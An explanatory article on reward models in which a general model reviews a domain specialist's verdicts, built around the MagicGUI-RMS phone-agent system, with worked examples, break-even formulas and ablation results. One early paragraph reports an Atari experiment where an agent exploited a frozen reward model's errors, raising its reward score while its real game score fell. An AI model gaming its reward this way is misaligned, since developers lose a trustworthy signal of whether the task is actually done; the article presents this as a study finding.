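# When a general reward model checks a domain specialist's verdicts

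## Background: specialist and general reward models, and the four outcomes of a review

A reward model scores or judges another model's output so that developers can use the judgement for training or selection. Developers use it in place of a person because no one can write a formula for "a helpful answer" or "the right button to press next", and paying people to grade everything a system produces during training would cost too much. They therefore collect judgements on a limited sample, usually from people and sometimes from another AI model, train a reward model to imitate those judgements, and use it to grade the rest.

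Some systems use two reward models in sequence. The first, a specialist tuned to one domain, gives a verdict on whether an output is acceptable. If it rejects the output, it may also propose a replacement, called the correction. A general-purpose model, the reviewer, then upholds or reverses the verdict. *MagicGUI-RMS* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of this kind from the phone maker Honor, for agents (programs that take actions by themselves) that operate apps by tapping and typing. The specialist passes its verdict, its reason and its correction to a general model, which checks them. Such a review can make the final verdicts better or worse than the specialist's own, or change nothing.

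### From human feedback to a score

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out the basic arrangement. A user gives feedback on what an agent does, and a reward model learns from that feedback what the user approves of. The agent then learns by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which it comes to repeat whatever the reward model scores highly. The approach assumes that, for many tasks, people find it easier to recognise a good outcome than to produce one.

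The reward model is the weak spot. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its actual game score fell sharply, because it had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rated as good. During training, the agent drifts towards the reward model's errors, so they don't simply average out. This is one reason to want something checking the reward model.

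*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists two uses for reward models besides training an agent directly. A system can generate several candidate answers and let the reward model pick the best one. Developers can also use the reward model as a filter, keeping only the highly rated outputs as examples for the next round of training. An error does more harm in the second case, because the next model learns to repeat a bad example that passes the filter, whereas a bad pick spoils only one answer.

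The judgement itself comes in two main forms. A discriminative reward model returns a single number, a scalar score. In the architecture that *RRC* (2026) describes, the request and the response go together into a language model, and a linear projection (a weighted sum) turns the model's last internal representation into one number. Training typically uses pairs of responses, one of which the labeller preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common choice, the probability that response A beats response B is

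P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Training adjusts the weights until the preferred responses tend to score higher. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself.

A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, which may be just the letter of the better response or a full critique ending in a verdict. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), generative models also perform better on data unlike their training data. A reviewer can check a sentence like "the form requires a surname, but the agent typed a first name" against the screenshot, but it can't do much with a bare score of 2.3.

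Written reasoning doesn't guarantee a better training signal, though. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reasoned in writing before answering beat answer-only ones on a fixed test, but usually fell behind them once the researchers trained a model against them. The experiments used a learned "gold" reward model as the standard, so the result concerns agreement with that model rather than with people. It is still a reason not to treat benchmark accuracy as a measure of a reward model's value in training.

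### Why developers tune an evaluator to one domain

A general reward model learns from preferences about many kinds of conversation, and those preferences don't always match what a particular task requires. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a search system fetches documents and a language model answers from them. A good judge of these answers must check whether the documents support them and, when the documents don't contain the answer, must rank a refusal above a fluent but made-up answer.

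In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) built specialist reward models for this job. They took questions from a dataset of search queries, had fifteen language models answer them, and used another model to label the answers. They then paired the answers so that the better one addresses the question and is supported by the documents, while the worse one either doesn't address the question or isn't supported. In a tenth of the pairs, the documents don't contain an answer and the better response is a refusal. They used about 4,000 pairs to tune reward models with 7 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size).

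On ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 response pairs, the 24-billion-parameter specialist scored the better response higher in 75.2% of cases. The best general model that also gives scalar scores, at 27 billion parameters, did so in 59.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the difference came from a few kinds of case. When the documents held no answer, the specialist scored the refusal above the unsupported answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 23.2% for the general model. The general model was better at judging the completeness of summaries, by 69.7% to 65.3%.

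The more striking comparison, between the specialist's 75.2% and the scores of general models with 70 billion parameters or more, exaggerates the gap because those models were scored under a stricter rule. They write their judgements, and the benchmark counts a written judgement as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders of presentation, so guessing scores 25%. Under this rule, a general judge of 70 billion parameters scored 51.4%, and DeepSeek-R1, a general model of 685 billion parameters that had not been tuned for judging, scored 51.9%. Coman and colleagues also tuned written-judgement versions of their own models on the same pairs, and the best of those, at 14 billion parameters, scored 53.9%. Under the same rule, then, the specialist leads a judge five times its size by a much smaller margin of 2.5 points. However, the larger judge had learned from 680,000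 pairs, and the 14-billion-parameter model had scored only 37.3% before tuning.

The documents matter at least as much as the pairs, because the specialist became good by practicing checking answers against the right evidence. When Coman and colleagues trained the 24-billion-parameter scalar model without the retrieved documents, its accuracy fell to 56.9%, about the same as the general models.

### What the tuning costs

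The same specialists did poorly on RAG-RewardBench, a second benchmark nominally about their own domain. They scored between 59.2% and 63.1%, while the general scalar models scored between 67.3% and 74.1%. Coman and colleagues blame the benchmark. When they deleted its documents, the general models lost only about 4 points and the specialists improved, which suggests that the documents often have little bearing on which answer is better. They may well be right, but a specialist in real use will sometimes get irrelevant documents too, and on this evidence it then does worse than a general model that relies on them less.

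Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, make the broader claim that judges trained on narrow data struggle outside it. Their example is Skywork-Critic-70B, a model tuned for judging, which does well on RewardBench, a widely used test of preference judgements, and poorly on JudgeBench, a set of harder pairs from knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The scores are 90.45% and 65.81%. By itself that drop proves very little, since general models drop as well. It helps to put tuned judges beside general models of the same size, using the accuracies that Qian and colleagues measured:

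| Model | Tuned for judging | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-70B | yes | 90.45 | 65.81 | 74.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | no | 89.87 | 67.08 | 85.17 |
| ArmoRM-8B | yes | 88.44 | 55.81 | 69.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | no | 76.25 | 56.56 | 74.97 |

At 70 billion parameters, the tuned and general models score nearly the same on RewardBench and on JudgeBench, so tuning has little to do with the drop between the two benchmarks. RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences in content, supports Qian and colleagues better than their own example does, because the tuned model trails there by more than 10 points. Of the small models, the tuned one leads by 12 points on RewardBench but has no lead on JudgeBench. These comparisons are not controlled, because the models in each pair differ in more than the tuning. They do fit the view that the gains from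 tuning are largely limited to data like the tuning data, which is the argument for having a broader model check a specialist's verdicts.

### The four outcomes of a review

Each verdict is right or wrong, and the reviewer either upholds or reverses it, so a review has four possible outcomes. Here is an invented example of each, for an agent that operates a phone.

- The specialist is right and the reviewer upholds the verdict. The user wants Bluetooth on, and the agent taps the Wi-Fi switch. The specialist rejects the tap and the reviewer agrees. The review took time and changed nothing.
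- The specialist is wrong and the reviewer reverses the verdict, which is a catch. The user wants to send a photo to Ana. The agent has opened a chat with Anna by mistake, and presses the back button. The specialist expects a tap on the attachment icon at this point, so it rejects the back press. The reviewer compares the name at the top of the screen with the request and restores the back press.
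- The specialist is wrong and the reviewer upholds the verdict. The user wants a restaurant table on 4 May. The agent types 05/04 into a form that puts the day first, which asks for 5 April. The specialist accepts this, the reviewer reads the date the same way, and the booking goes through.
- The specialist is right and the reviewer reverses the verdict, which is a wrong overrule. In a certain clock app only a long press deletes an alarm; a tap opens an editing screen that has no delete button. The user wants the alarm gone, the agent taps it, and the specialist, which has learned this app, rejects the tap. The reviewer treats opening the alarm as a sensible first step and reverses.

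In these cases, the specialist made a false reject (rejecting a good output) when it rejected the back press, and a false accept (approving a bad output) when it passed the date.

Review improves the verdicts only through catches and damages them only through wrong overrules, so two rates describe a reviewer. The catch rate c is the share of the specialist's wrong verdicts that the reviewer reverses, and the wrong-overrule rate w is the share of the specialist's right verdicts that it reverses. Neither rate can be calculated from a log of how often the two models agree, because the log would record the Bluetooth and restaurant cases as agreements and the photo and alarm cases as disagreements. Telling apart the two cases in each pair requires knowing the correct answer.

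These outcomes also don't cover the specialist's proposed correction. A specialist could rightly reject the Wi-Fi tap and then propose switching on aeroplane mode. The reviewer should uphold the verdict but reject the correction.

### Earlier and neighbouring designs

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which uses narrow evaluators to help train broader systems. A user first trains an agent, A₁, on a task simple enough to judge unaided. Agent A_{k−1} then helps the user evaluate outcomes while the user trains the next agent, A_k, on a more general task. Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading and grading whole novels would take the user far too long, so other agents help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and tracing how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues also imagine one agent breaking an evaluation into parts while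 another, more like a reviewer, looks for aspects the first has left out.

In their scheme a human still gives the final feedback, while in a specialist–reviewer pair a second model does. This makes it more pressing to answer a question they left open, which is whether the narrower agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next one or the set-up can dampen them. Among other remedies, they suggest training agents to look for such mistakes and counteract them, which is what a reviewer attempts to do.

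Li and colleagues call their pair "hierarchical", but the word is also used for designs that involve no review. *ALARM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first gives each response a holistic score for overall quality. If that score falls below a threshold, it is final. If it clears the threshold, *ALARM* adds scores for particular aspects, such as factual accuracy, after mapping them to positive values. The narrow judgement therefore comes after the broad one and can only add reward, not mark the broad one as mistaken.

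Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, train a single model to score steps in mathematical reasoning. They train it on both individual steps and merged pairs of consecutive steps, so that it learns to credit a later step that corrects an earlier mistake. In use, it scores one step at a time. The hierarchy is in the training data, and no second model receives the scores.

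A closer family is meta-judging, which Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) survey in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*. An ordinary judge receives a request and the answers to it. A meta-judge also receives the first judge's evaluation, which it validates, corrects or criticises. The reviewer fits this definition exactly, but systems differ in how they use the ruling. Some have several models score a judgement and discard it if the combined score is too low. In others, the meta-judge receives a pool of judgements and either picks the best or writes its own. In still others, one model acts in turn as actor, judge and meta-judge, and is trained on its preferences among its own judgements. In MagicGUI-RMS, the reviewer receives a single verdict from a separate, narrower model, and the reviewer's ruling determines which action enters the agent's training data.

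## How the two-level evaluator works, step by step

A phone agent repeatedly looks at a screenshot, chooses one action, such as tapping a button or typing a name, and looks at the resulting screen. In Honor's own data, an average task takes four such steps. MagicGUI-RMS evaluates each step separately. It selects an action to serve as the right answer for that step, and the agent later trains on these selections.

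*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical user interfaces (GUIs), arranges the three main sources of reward for these agents in a pyramid. Hand-written rules form the base and are the most precise. Learned reward models, in the middle, provide more frequent feedback. At the top, a general language model acts as judge. It can handle the broadest range of tasks but may hallucinate. MagicGUI-RMS uses all three. Rules label the training data for its specialist, which is a learned reward model, and its reviewer is a general model acting as judge.

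### The agent's proposal and the specialist's verdict

The agent's part takes one line:

a_pred = π_Agent(x, s, h_{1:t−1})

Here x is the user's instruction, s is the current screen, and h_{1:t−1} is the history of every step before the current one, t. The agent's policy, π_Agent, is the function that turns a situation into a proposed action, a_pred.

The specialist receives the instruction, the screen and the history, together with the proposed action:

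z_DS = (x, s, a_pred, h_{1:t−1})

It returns up to four things:

(y_DS, r_DS, a_corr, r_corr) = f_DS(z_DS)

Li and colleagues call the specialist, f_DS, the "Domain-Specific Reward Model" (DS-RM). Its verdict, y_DS, is 1 if it accepts the action and 0 if it rejects it, and r_DS is its written reason. The specialist also writes a correction, a_corr, and a short explanation of the correction, r_corr, but only if it rejects the action.

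The specialist is a neural network, Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that reads both images and text. Li and colleagues describe it as checking actions against deterministic rules of the interface, but it doesn't run those rules. They tuned it on examples that the rules had labelled, so it learned to imitate them. It can misapply a rule it has learned, and on an unfamiliar screen it may have nothing relevant to apply.

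### What the reviewer receives and returns

The reviewer, or "General-Purpose Reward Model" (GP-RM), receives everything that the specialist received and everything that the specialist produced:

z_GP = (z_DS, y_DS, r_DS, a_corr, r_corr)

It returns three things:

(y_GP, e_GP, s_GP) = f_GP(z_GP)

- y_GP is the ruling on the verdict, that is, whether the specialist's decision is reliable.
- e_GP is a yes-or-no judgement of whether the agent has completed the user's task.
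- s_GP is a preference about actions, which guides the agent. Li and colleagues also describe it as the "operational intent" that the agent should adopt next, so it may contain more than a choice between two options.

The specialist has no output that corresponds to e_GP, so the reviewer alone decides whether a task is finished. *UI-Genie* (2025), an earlier system with a single reward model, checks for completion without a separate output. It treats "task completed" as an action the agent can take, and its reward model judges that action like any other, given the steps so far.

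The reviewer is GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024. Li and colleagues don't train it, and they say it fills this role in the early stages of the system's self-improvement. Because it was not trained on the specialist's data, its only information about Honor's standards comes from the prompt and the specialist's reasons. Li and colleagues do not include the prompt in the paper.

One more formula selects the action that the agent will learn from:

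a* = argmax_{a ∈ {a_pred, a_corr}} R_GP(a | z_GP)

R_GP(a | z_GP) is the reviewer's score for an action a, given everything in z_GP. The curly brackets list the two candidates, the agent's action and the specialist's correction. a* is the candidate that argmax selects, the one with the higher score, and it goes into the agent's training set as the right action for that situation. Cases where the reviewer disagrees with the specialist go into the specialist's training set.

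Li and colleagues define R_GP only as the reviewer's "evaluation procedure", which leaves open whether GPT-4o scores each action or just names the better one. The difference matters when both actions are bad, because only scores could show that.

The reviewer gets the same instruction, screenshot and history as the specialist, plus the specialist's output. It gets no manual for the app and no additional screenshot. Li and colleagues write that it validates the specialist's reasoning "within a wider contextual space", but the wider context has to come from what GPT-4o already knows and from how well it reads the material.

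Neither list includes the screen that follows the action, so both models have to predict what a tap will do. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* describes a shift in the other direction, towards rewards based on changes a program can verify in the environment, such as a switch that is now on. A reviewer would still be necessary because, as the survey notes, such checks remain incomplete when the goal is ambiguous or depends on a particular user's preferences.

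### How Honor made the specialist's training data

The specialist learned from MagicGUI-RMS-72k, a dataset of 72,922 samples, of which 38,909 are positive and 34,013 are negative. Each sample presents a situation and an action, with a label for whether the action is right. Li and colleagues list the dataset as free of manual annotation because software produced the labels. But the software started from MagicGUI-Agent-39k, a human-annotated set of about 39,000 steps from 9,890 recorded tasks. It compares other actions with the reference action, a_gt, from those annotations.

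The software produced the samples in three ways.

Li and colleagues ran MagicGUI, an earlier phone agent from Honor, on the recorded situations. Rules then compared its action with the reference on three points. The action had to be of the same type, such as a tap or a scroll. The coordinates had to fall inside a valid region of the screen. Any text had to be correct, or the operation had to match the intended one. Actions that passed all three checks became positive samples, and those that failed any check became hard negatives. For example, an agent asked to save a recipe might tap the share icon beside the bookmark. Such a sample is hard because the tap looks sensible and lands on a real button. Working agents also make these mistakes without being prompted to.

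**Deliberate mismatches.** Li and colleagues spoiled recordings of successful tasks. In some, they replaced the instruction with a related one that calls for different actions, as if the agent had misunderstood the user. In others, they joined pieces of different tasks into one incoherent history. MagicGUI then acted on the spoiled input, and its actions became easy negatives. For example, if the real instruction is to turn on Bluetooth and the substitute is to turn on Wi-Fi, the agent taps the Wi-Fi switch, which is correct only for the substitute.

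**Repaired actions from other agents.** Li and colleagues also collected actions from open-source agents and checked whether the intention behind each one matched the reference. Sometimes an agent had the right intention but acted in the wrong place, for instance by tapping just below the "Pay" button. The software then moved the tap into the valid region and kept the repaired action as a positive sample. Without this repair, the specialist might have learned to treat good plans as bad because of small position errors. The collected actions also supplied the moderate negatives.

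*UI-Genie* used a similar recipe for its single reward model, with rule checks, corrupted task histories and a search for hard negatives. The recipe is attractive because it takes few resources and produces several kinds of mistakes in a controlled way. But it also mislabels some actions, because many phone tasks have more than one good next step. For example, if the reference action is a tap on the arrow at the top of the screen and the agent reaches the same page with the phone's back command, the action types don't match, so the rule check labels a good action as a hard negative.

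The deliberate mismatches have a similar weakness. For example, turning on Bluetooth and turning on Wi-Fi may both begin with opening the settings. Under the rule as Li and colleagues write it, every action MagicGUI produces on a spoiled input counts as a negative, even a first step that suits both tasks.

A specialist trained on such labels will tend to reject valid but unusual actions. GPT-4o never trained on these labels, so there is no reason to expect it to share this tendency. A general reviewer could therefore plausibly catch these false rejects.

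### Why a false accept costs more than a false reject

Li and colleagues trained the specialist in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate example outputs of all four kinds: the verdict, the reason, the correction and the explanation. In the second, it learned by reinforcement, producing its own verdicts and receiving a reward for each:

- +1 if the verdict is right (y_DS = y_GT)
- −0.5 for a false accept (y_GT = 0 and y_DS = 1)
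- −0.2 for a false reject (y_GT = 1 and y_DS = 0)

y_GT is the correct label, 1 for a good action and 0 for a bad one. The full reward also has a part for grounding, which means linking an action to the right place on the screen. Li and colleagues took this part from the agent's training, where the agent earns 2 points if the type, position and text of its action match the reference and loses 2 points otherwise. A matching action also loses points for its distance from the centre of the target.

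The penalties differ because the verdicts feed into the agent's training data, where a false accept can give the agent a bad example to follow. A false reject is less dangerous because it mainly risks losing a good example or replacing it with a worse one.

It also makes sense for the specialist to lean toward rejecting, because the reviewer is better equipped to repair a false reject than a false accept. The reviewer sees the agent's original action and can restore it after a false reject, but after a false accept it has no correction from the specialist to use.

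It doesn't lean very far, however. A penalty of 0.5 is two and a half times a penalty of 0.2, which sounds severe, but the +1 for a right verdict dilutes the difference. Suppose that the specialist considers an action right with probability q. Its average reward for accepting is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × 0.5 = 1.5q − 0.5,

and its average reward for rejecting is

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 0.2 = 1 − 1.2q.

Accepting pays better as soon as 1.5q − 0.5 is greater than 1 − 1.2q, which happens when q is above 5/9, or about 56%. With equal penalties the threshold would be 50%. If right verdicts earned nothing, the same two penalties would push it up to 71%. So Honor's formula makes the specialist a little stricter than a neutral judge, and it would still pay to accept an action that has a 40% chance of being wrong. (The calculation leaves out the grounding rewards, which could move the threshold in either direction.)

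### The cinema booking

Li and colleagues use a cinema booking to illustrate the case for a reviewer. The agent is on the seat selection screen and proposes to click "Confirm Seat Selection". The specialist accepts the action. The reviewer finds that the screening date doesn't match the user's instruction and reverses the verdict.

We can follow this case through the formulas with invented dates. The instruction x is to book a film for Saturday. The screen s shows the seat plan for a Friday screening, and the proposed action a_pred is a click on the confirm button. Judged by the screen alone, a person would click it next, because the button is there, it's the right kind of control, and clicking it moves the booking forward. The specialist returns y_DS = 1 and a reason, r_DS. Li and colleagues attribute the mistake to "immediate interface cues".

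The reviewer then receives the instruction, the screen, the click, the history, and the specialist's acceptance and reason. It compares Saturday in the instruction with Friday on the screen. It rules (y_GP) that the specialist's decision is not reliable, which makes this a catch.

The specialist could have found the mismatch itself, because the instruction was part of its input and the date was on the screen, but it failed to connect the two. Its training data had even included deliberate mismatches between an instruction and the actions taken. The agent made the original mistake before the step under review, when it opened or accepted the wrong screening. After that, each click can look correct on its own screen and still take the user further towards the wrong ticket.

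Li and colleagues call the case representative of what goes wrong when the specialist works alone. It shows that a reviewer with no additional evidence can sometimes catch an error by reading the same evidence differently. A single example can't show how often this happens, or how often the reviewer objects to a correct date. Li and colleagues' tests of the specialist with and without the reviewer give more direct evidence of these rates.

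In this example, the agent should have gone back and chosen the Saturday screening. It hadn't proposed that, and the specialist had accepted the click, so it wrote no correction. The selection formula's only candidate is therefore the click that the reviewer has just objected to. Applied literally, the formula would select that click and add it to the training data. Li and colleagues presumably don't intend this, since they write elsewhere that only actions that pass verification go back to the agent. If so, the system discards the step, which keeps the bad example out of the training data but leaves the agent without a good example of what to do when the date is wrong.

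### The reviewer sees the verdict before it rules

The list z_GP always contains y_DS and r_DS, so the reviewer has the specialist's decision and the reasons for it when it judges an action. In a blind review, GPT-4o would first judge the action from the specialist's input, z_DS, and receive the verdict only afterwards.

One good reason to show the reviewer the verdict is that the specialist may know something about an app that the reviewer doesn't. In the alarm example, a sentence in r_DS saying that only a long press deletes the alarm could prevent the wrong overrule. Checking a stated reason may also be easier than judging the action without one, and one call to GPT-4o costs less than two.

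The drawback is that agreement between the two models becomes hard to interpret. Two judges reaching the same verdict separately is some evidence for it, but if one has read the other's conclusion first, the agreement may be deference. A record of upheld verdicts doesn't show how much of the agreement is deference. The cinema case shows that GPT-4o sometimes reverses a verdict it has seen, but measuring how strongly a visible verdict influences a later judgement takes other experiments.

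After a rejection, the input also favours the specialist's correction over the agent's action. The correction reaches the reviewer with an explanation, r_corr, and the specialist's reason for rejecting the agent's action, but the input has no place for the agent's own reasons. If the specialist has made a false reject, the reviewer has to work out the case for the agent's action by itself. Developers could reduce this imbalance by passing on the agent's reasoning too. They could also show the two actions in random order without explanations, though the reviewer would then lose any knowledge of the app that the specialist's explanations contain.

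### A choice between two actions

The selection formula allows at most two candidates, and this sets a limit on what even a perfect reviewer could do:

| Specialist's verdict | Agent's action | Correction | Best result that review can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | right | none | The agent's action stands |
| Accept | wrong | none | The reviewer objects, with no right action to select |
| Reject | right | right or wrong | The reviewer restores the agent's action |
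| Reject | wrong | right | The correction replaces the agent's action |
| Reject | wrong | wrong | The reviewer has no right action to select |

The example of a Wi-Fi tap corrected to aeroplane mode belongs in the last row. The reviewer can detect that the correction is wrong, and the system then stores the case to train the specialist further, but the selection formula still returns one of the two wrong actions.

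On MagicGUI-Agent-39k, Honor's agent matched the reference action exactly in 74.1% of steps before any training on the reviewer's selections. That is roughly 740 right and 260 wrong in every 1,000 steps. Suppose (these figures are invented) that the specialist rejects 200 of the 260 wrong actions and that its correction is right in 120 of those cases. A perfect reviewer would restore every good action the specialist had rejected and choose every good correction, for a total of 740 + 120 = 860 right selections. The other 140 would still be wrong, because in 60 of them the specialist accepted the bad action and wrote no correction, and in 80 both candidates are wrong. Only a better agent, a better specialist or a third candidate could reduce that number.

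How often both candidates are wrong depends partly on how similar the agent and the specialist are. Li and colleagues built both from Qwen3-VL-8B and trained both on data drawn from the same 39,000 annotated steps. The specialist may well fail on the same screens as the agent, so its corrections could be least reliable on the steps that need them most. However, the agent chose the right type of action in 88.7% of steps, so more than half of its errors had the right type but the wrong target or text. A specialist with precise knowledge of screen layouts has a fair chance of fixing those.

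s_GP doesn't solve this problem, because the formula doesn't turn the reviewer's advice into a candidate. Even if the reviewer advised the agent to "go back and choose the Saturday screening", as it presumably could, that advice couldn't become the selected action. *Look Before You Leap* takes a different approach with GUI-Critic-R1, a critic that judges an action before the agent carries it out. Its training includes a "suggestion reward", which is meant to make the critic's feedback more reliable. A critic that makes suggestions can propose a new action, but that suggestion may also be wrong. In a system like Honor's, an action suggested by the reviewer would enter the training data without a second model having checked it.

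A more modest change would be to let the reviewer answer "neither". This works well enough for training data, because the system can leave the step out. But the omitted steps would be the ones on which both the agent and the specialist failed, so the agent would get the fewest new examples of those situations. The change is less satisfactory while the agent is operating a phone, a use Li and colleagues also have in mind, since they describe the system as finding and refining wrong actions during execution. The agent would still need a next action, so it would have to propose another and go through the review again.

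## When a second opinion raises accuracy

Whether a review raises accuracy depends on the catch rate, the wrong-overrule rate and how often the specialist is wrong to begin with.

Let e be the specialist's error rate, the share of its verdicts that are wrong. The reviewer reverses a share c of these, which raises accuracy by e·c. The remaining verdicts, a share 1 − e, are right. The reviewer reverses a share w of them, which lowers accuracy by (1 − e)·w. The change in accuracy, Δ, is therefore

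Δ = e·c − (1 − e)·w.

Review helps when Δ is above zero, which means that

c / w > (1 − e) / e.

The right-hand side is the specialist's ratio of right to wrong verdicts. If the specialist errs on 33.3% of cases, the ratio is 2, so the catch rate has to be more than twice the wrong-overrule rate. If it errs on only 2.7% of cases, the catch rate has to be more than 36 times the wrong-overrule rate.

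Suppose a hypothetical reviewer catches 40% of wrong verdicts and wrongly overrules 4% of right ones. In 1,000 verdicts from the weaker specialist, it catches 133 of the 333 errors and overrules 27 of the 667 right verdicts, so accuracy rises by more than 10 points. In 1,000 verdicts from the better specialist, it catches 11 of the 27 errors and overrules 39 of the 973 right verdicts, so accuracy falls by almost 3 points. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the better specialist makes too few errors for the reviewer's corrections to outnumber its mistakes.

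Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, found this pattern in models that reconsidered their own answers. They used an equivalent formula, with one rate for keeping right answers and another for fixing wrong ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model Llama3-8B improved from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama3-8B fixed 44.9% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8.3% of its right ones, a ratio of about 5.4, and needed only 2.4 to break even. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 23.9% and spoiled 3.2%, a better ratio of about 7.5, but it needed 14.6 because it started from a higher accuracy.

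If the wrong-overrule rate w is too high, review lowers accuracy even when the reviewer catches every error. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same formula for any model call that revises an earlier output, and gives this limit on w as 1/19, or 5.3%, at a starting accuracy of 95%. For a specialist that is right 97.3% of the time, the limit is 2.8%.

The catch rate might also fall as the specialist improves, because the errors that remain are harder to spot. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a model with 94% accuracy fixed only 16.7% of its own errors, while two weaker models fixed 26.8% and 29.1%. Not all of Yang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On GSM8K, Llama3-70B was right 90.7% of the time and fixed 48.1% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model with 61.2% accuracy fixed only 5.6%. In both studies the models checked their own work, so the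 results may not apply to a separate reviewer. Still, it would be risky to measure c on a weak specialist and assume it will be the same for a strong one.

### Why the reviewer's own accuracy is a poor guide

An obvious way to choose a reviewer is to test several models alone and pick the most accurate. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, show how badly this can go. Two small models, Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, each answered 803 of the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly when working alone. Each then read a third model's answers, with their justifications, and gave its own final answer. The drafts were right on 786 questions, so there were 214 errors to fix. The rates below follow from Bui and Mai's counts:

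| Reviewer | Right when alone | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | c | w | c/w | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 45.8% | 15.5% | 3.0 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 43.5% | 8.4% | 5.2 | 813 |

The break-even ratio was 786/214, or about 3.7. GPT-5.4-mini exceeded it and Haiku-4-5 did not. Haiku-4-5 made the answers worse even though it was more accurate alone than the model it was reviewing and fixed slightly more errors than GPT-5.4-mini. A model's solo accuracy measures how well it answers questions from scratch, which is a different task from deciding whether to keep an existing answer.

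The rates also depend on which models work together, and in which roles. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 and Mistral the same 500 arithmetic problems, then had each solve them again after reading the other's worked solutions. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but made 114 of its 419 right answers wrong, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers, made 10 of its 173 right answers wrong, and rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Each model was revising its own answers with help, which is not quite the same as reviewing another model's. Still, the results suggest that c and w are not fixed properties of a model that developers could look up before building a pair.

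### The MagicGUI-RMS ablation

Li and colleagues ran an ablation, which tests a system with some of its parts removed. They tested the specialist alone, the reviewer (GPT-4o) alone and the two together on held-out data from MagicGUI-RMS-72k. The figures are percentages of steps judged correctly. The unseen apps are 21 apps that appear only in the test data.

| Apps | Difficulty | Specialist alone | Reviewer alone | Both | Change from review |
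|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Easy | 93.1 | 87.6 | 93.6 | +0.5 |
| All | Moderate | 97.3 | 54.6 | 96.1 | −1.2 |
| All | Hard | 66.7 | 33.5 | 68.0 | +1.3 |
| Unseen | Easy | 92.4 | 86.5 | 93.1 | +0.7 |
| Unseen | Moderate | 98.2 | 54.8 | 96.6 | −1.6 |
| Unseen | Hard | 63.0 | 31.7 | 65.5 | +2.5 |

Review helped most on hard cases, where the specialist was weakest, and did harm on moderate cases, where the specialist was strongest. This is consistent with the break-even ratio, which is about 2 on hard cases, 13.5 on easy ones and 36 on moderate ones. The harm on moderate cases contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that the reviewer "consistently further improves performance" when it joins the specialist. Whether review helped overall depends on how common each kind of case is. With equal numbers of all three, the net gain would be 0.2 points.

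The gain on hard cases and the loss on moderate ones were both larger in unseen apps than in familiar apps, where they were only +0.8 and −0.9 points. The larger gain on hard cases fits the idea that a general model is most useful where the specialist has not been trained. But the specialist's higher error rate on hard cases in unseen apps (37.0% against 31.7%) could explain the difference by itself, even if the reviewer was no better at judging unseen apps. If c were 22.7% and w were 9.3% in both groups, for example, the formula would give gains of about 0.8 points in familiar apps and 2.5 in unseen ones.

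#### What the difficulty levels contain

Oddly, the specialist did better on moderate cases than on easy ones, probably because the levels describe where the bad actions came from rather than how hard they are for this model to judge. Easy ones came from the deliberate mismatches, moderate ones from open-source agents, and hard ones from the mistakes of Honor's own agent. Li and colleagues define the levels only for bad actions, although the test data as a whole also contains good ones.

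The scores suggest that the hard group consists mostly of bad actions. GPT-4o got only 33.5% of it right, and a small general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got 7.6%. Guessing at random would give 50% on any mixture of good and bad actions. A score of 7.6% makes sense if the model accepts almost anything that looks plausible and the group contains almost nothing that it ought to accept. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted even half of the good actions it saw, good actions could make up at most about 15% of the group. (This reasoning assumes that the scores measure only the yes-or-no verdict, as Li and colleagues' description of their metric implies.)

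In that case, most of the specialist's errors on hard cases were false accepts, and most of the reviewer's catches were like the one in the cinema booking, where it objected to an action the specialist had approved. The ablation would then provide little evidence about false rejects, which a reviewer trained on different data seemed well suited to correct.

The moderate group's makeup is less clear, because GPT-4o's 54.6% is compatible with many mixtures of good and bad actions. If this group also consists of bad actions, each wrong overrule approved a bad action that the specialist had rightly rejected. Honor's training formula penalises this kind of error most, so the loss of 1.2 points could matter more than its size suggests.

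#### What the averages imply about c and w

Li and colleagues do not report how many wrong verdicts the reviewer corrected or how many right ones it overturned. The accuracies before and after review give the difference between these two counts and a range for each, but not the counts themselves. Reitich applies this method to an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after revising its own work. It started with 9 wrong answers, so it corrected at most 9 and changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones.

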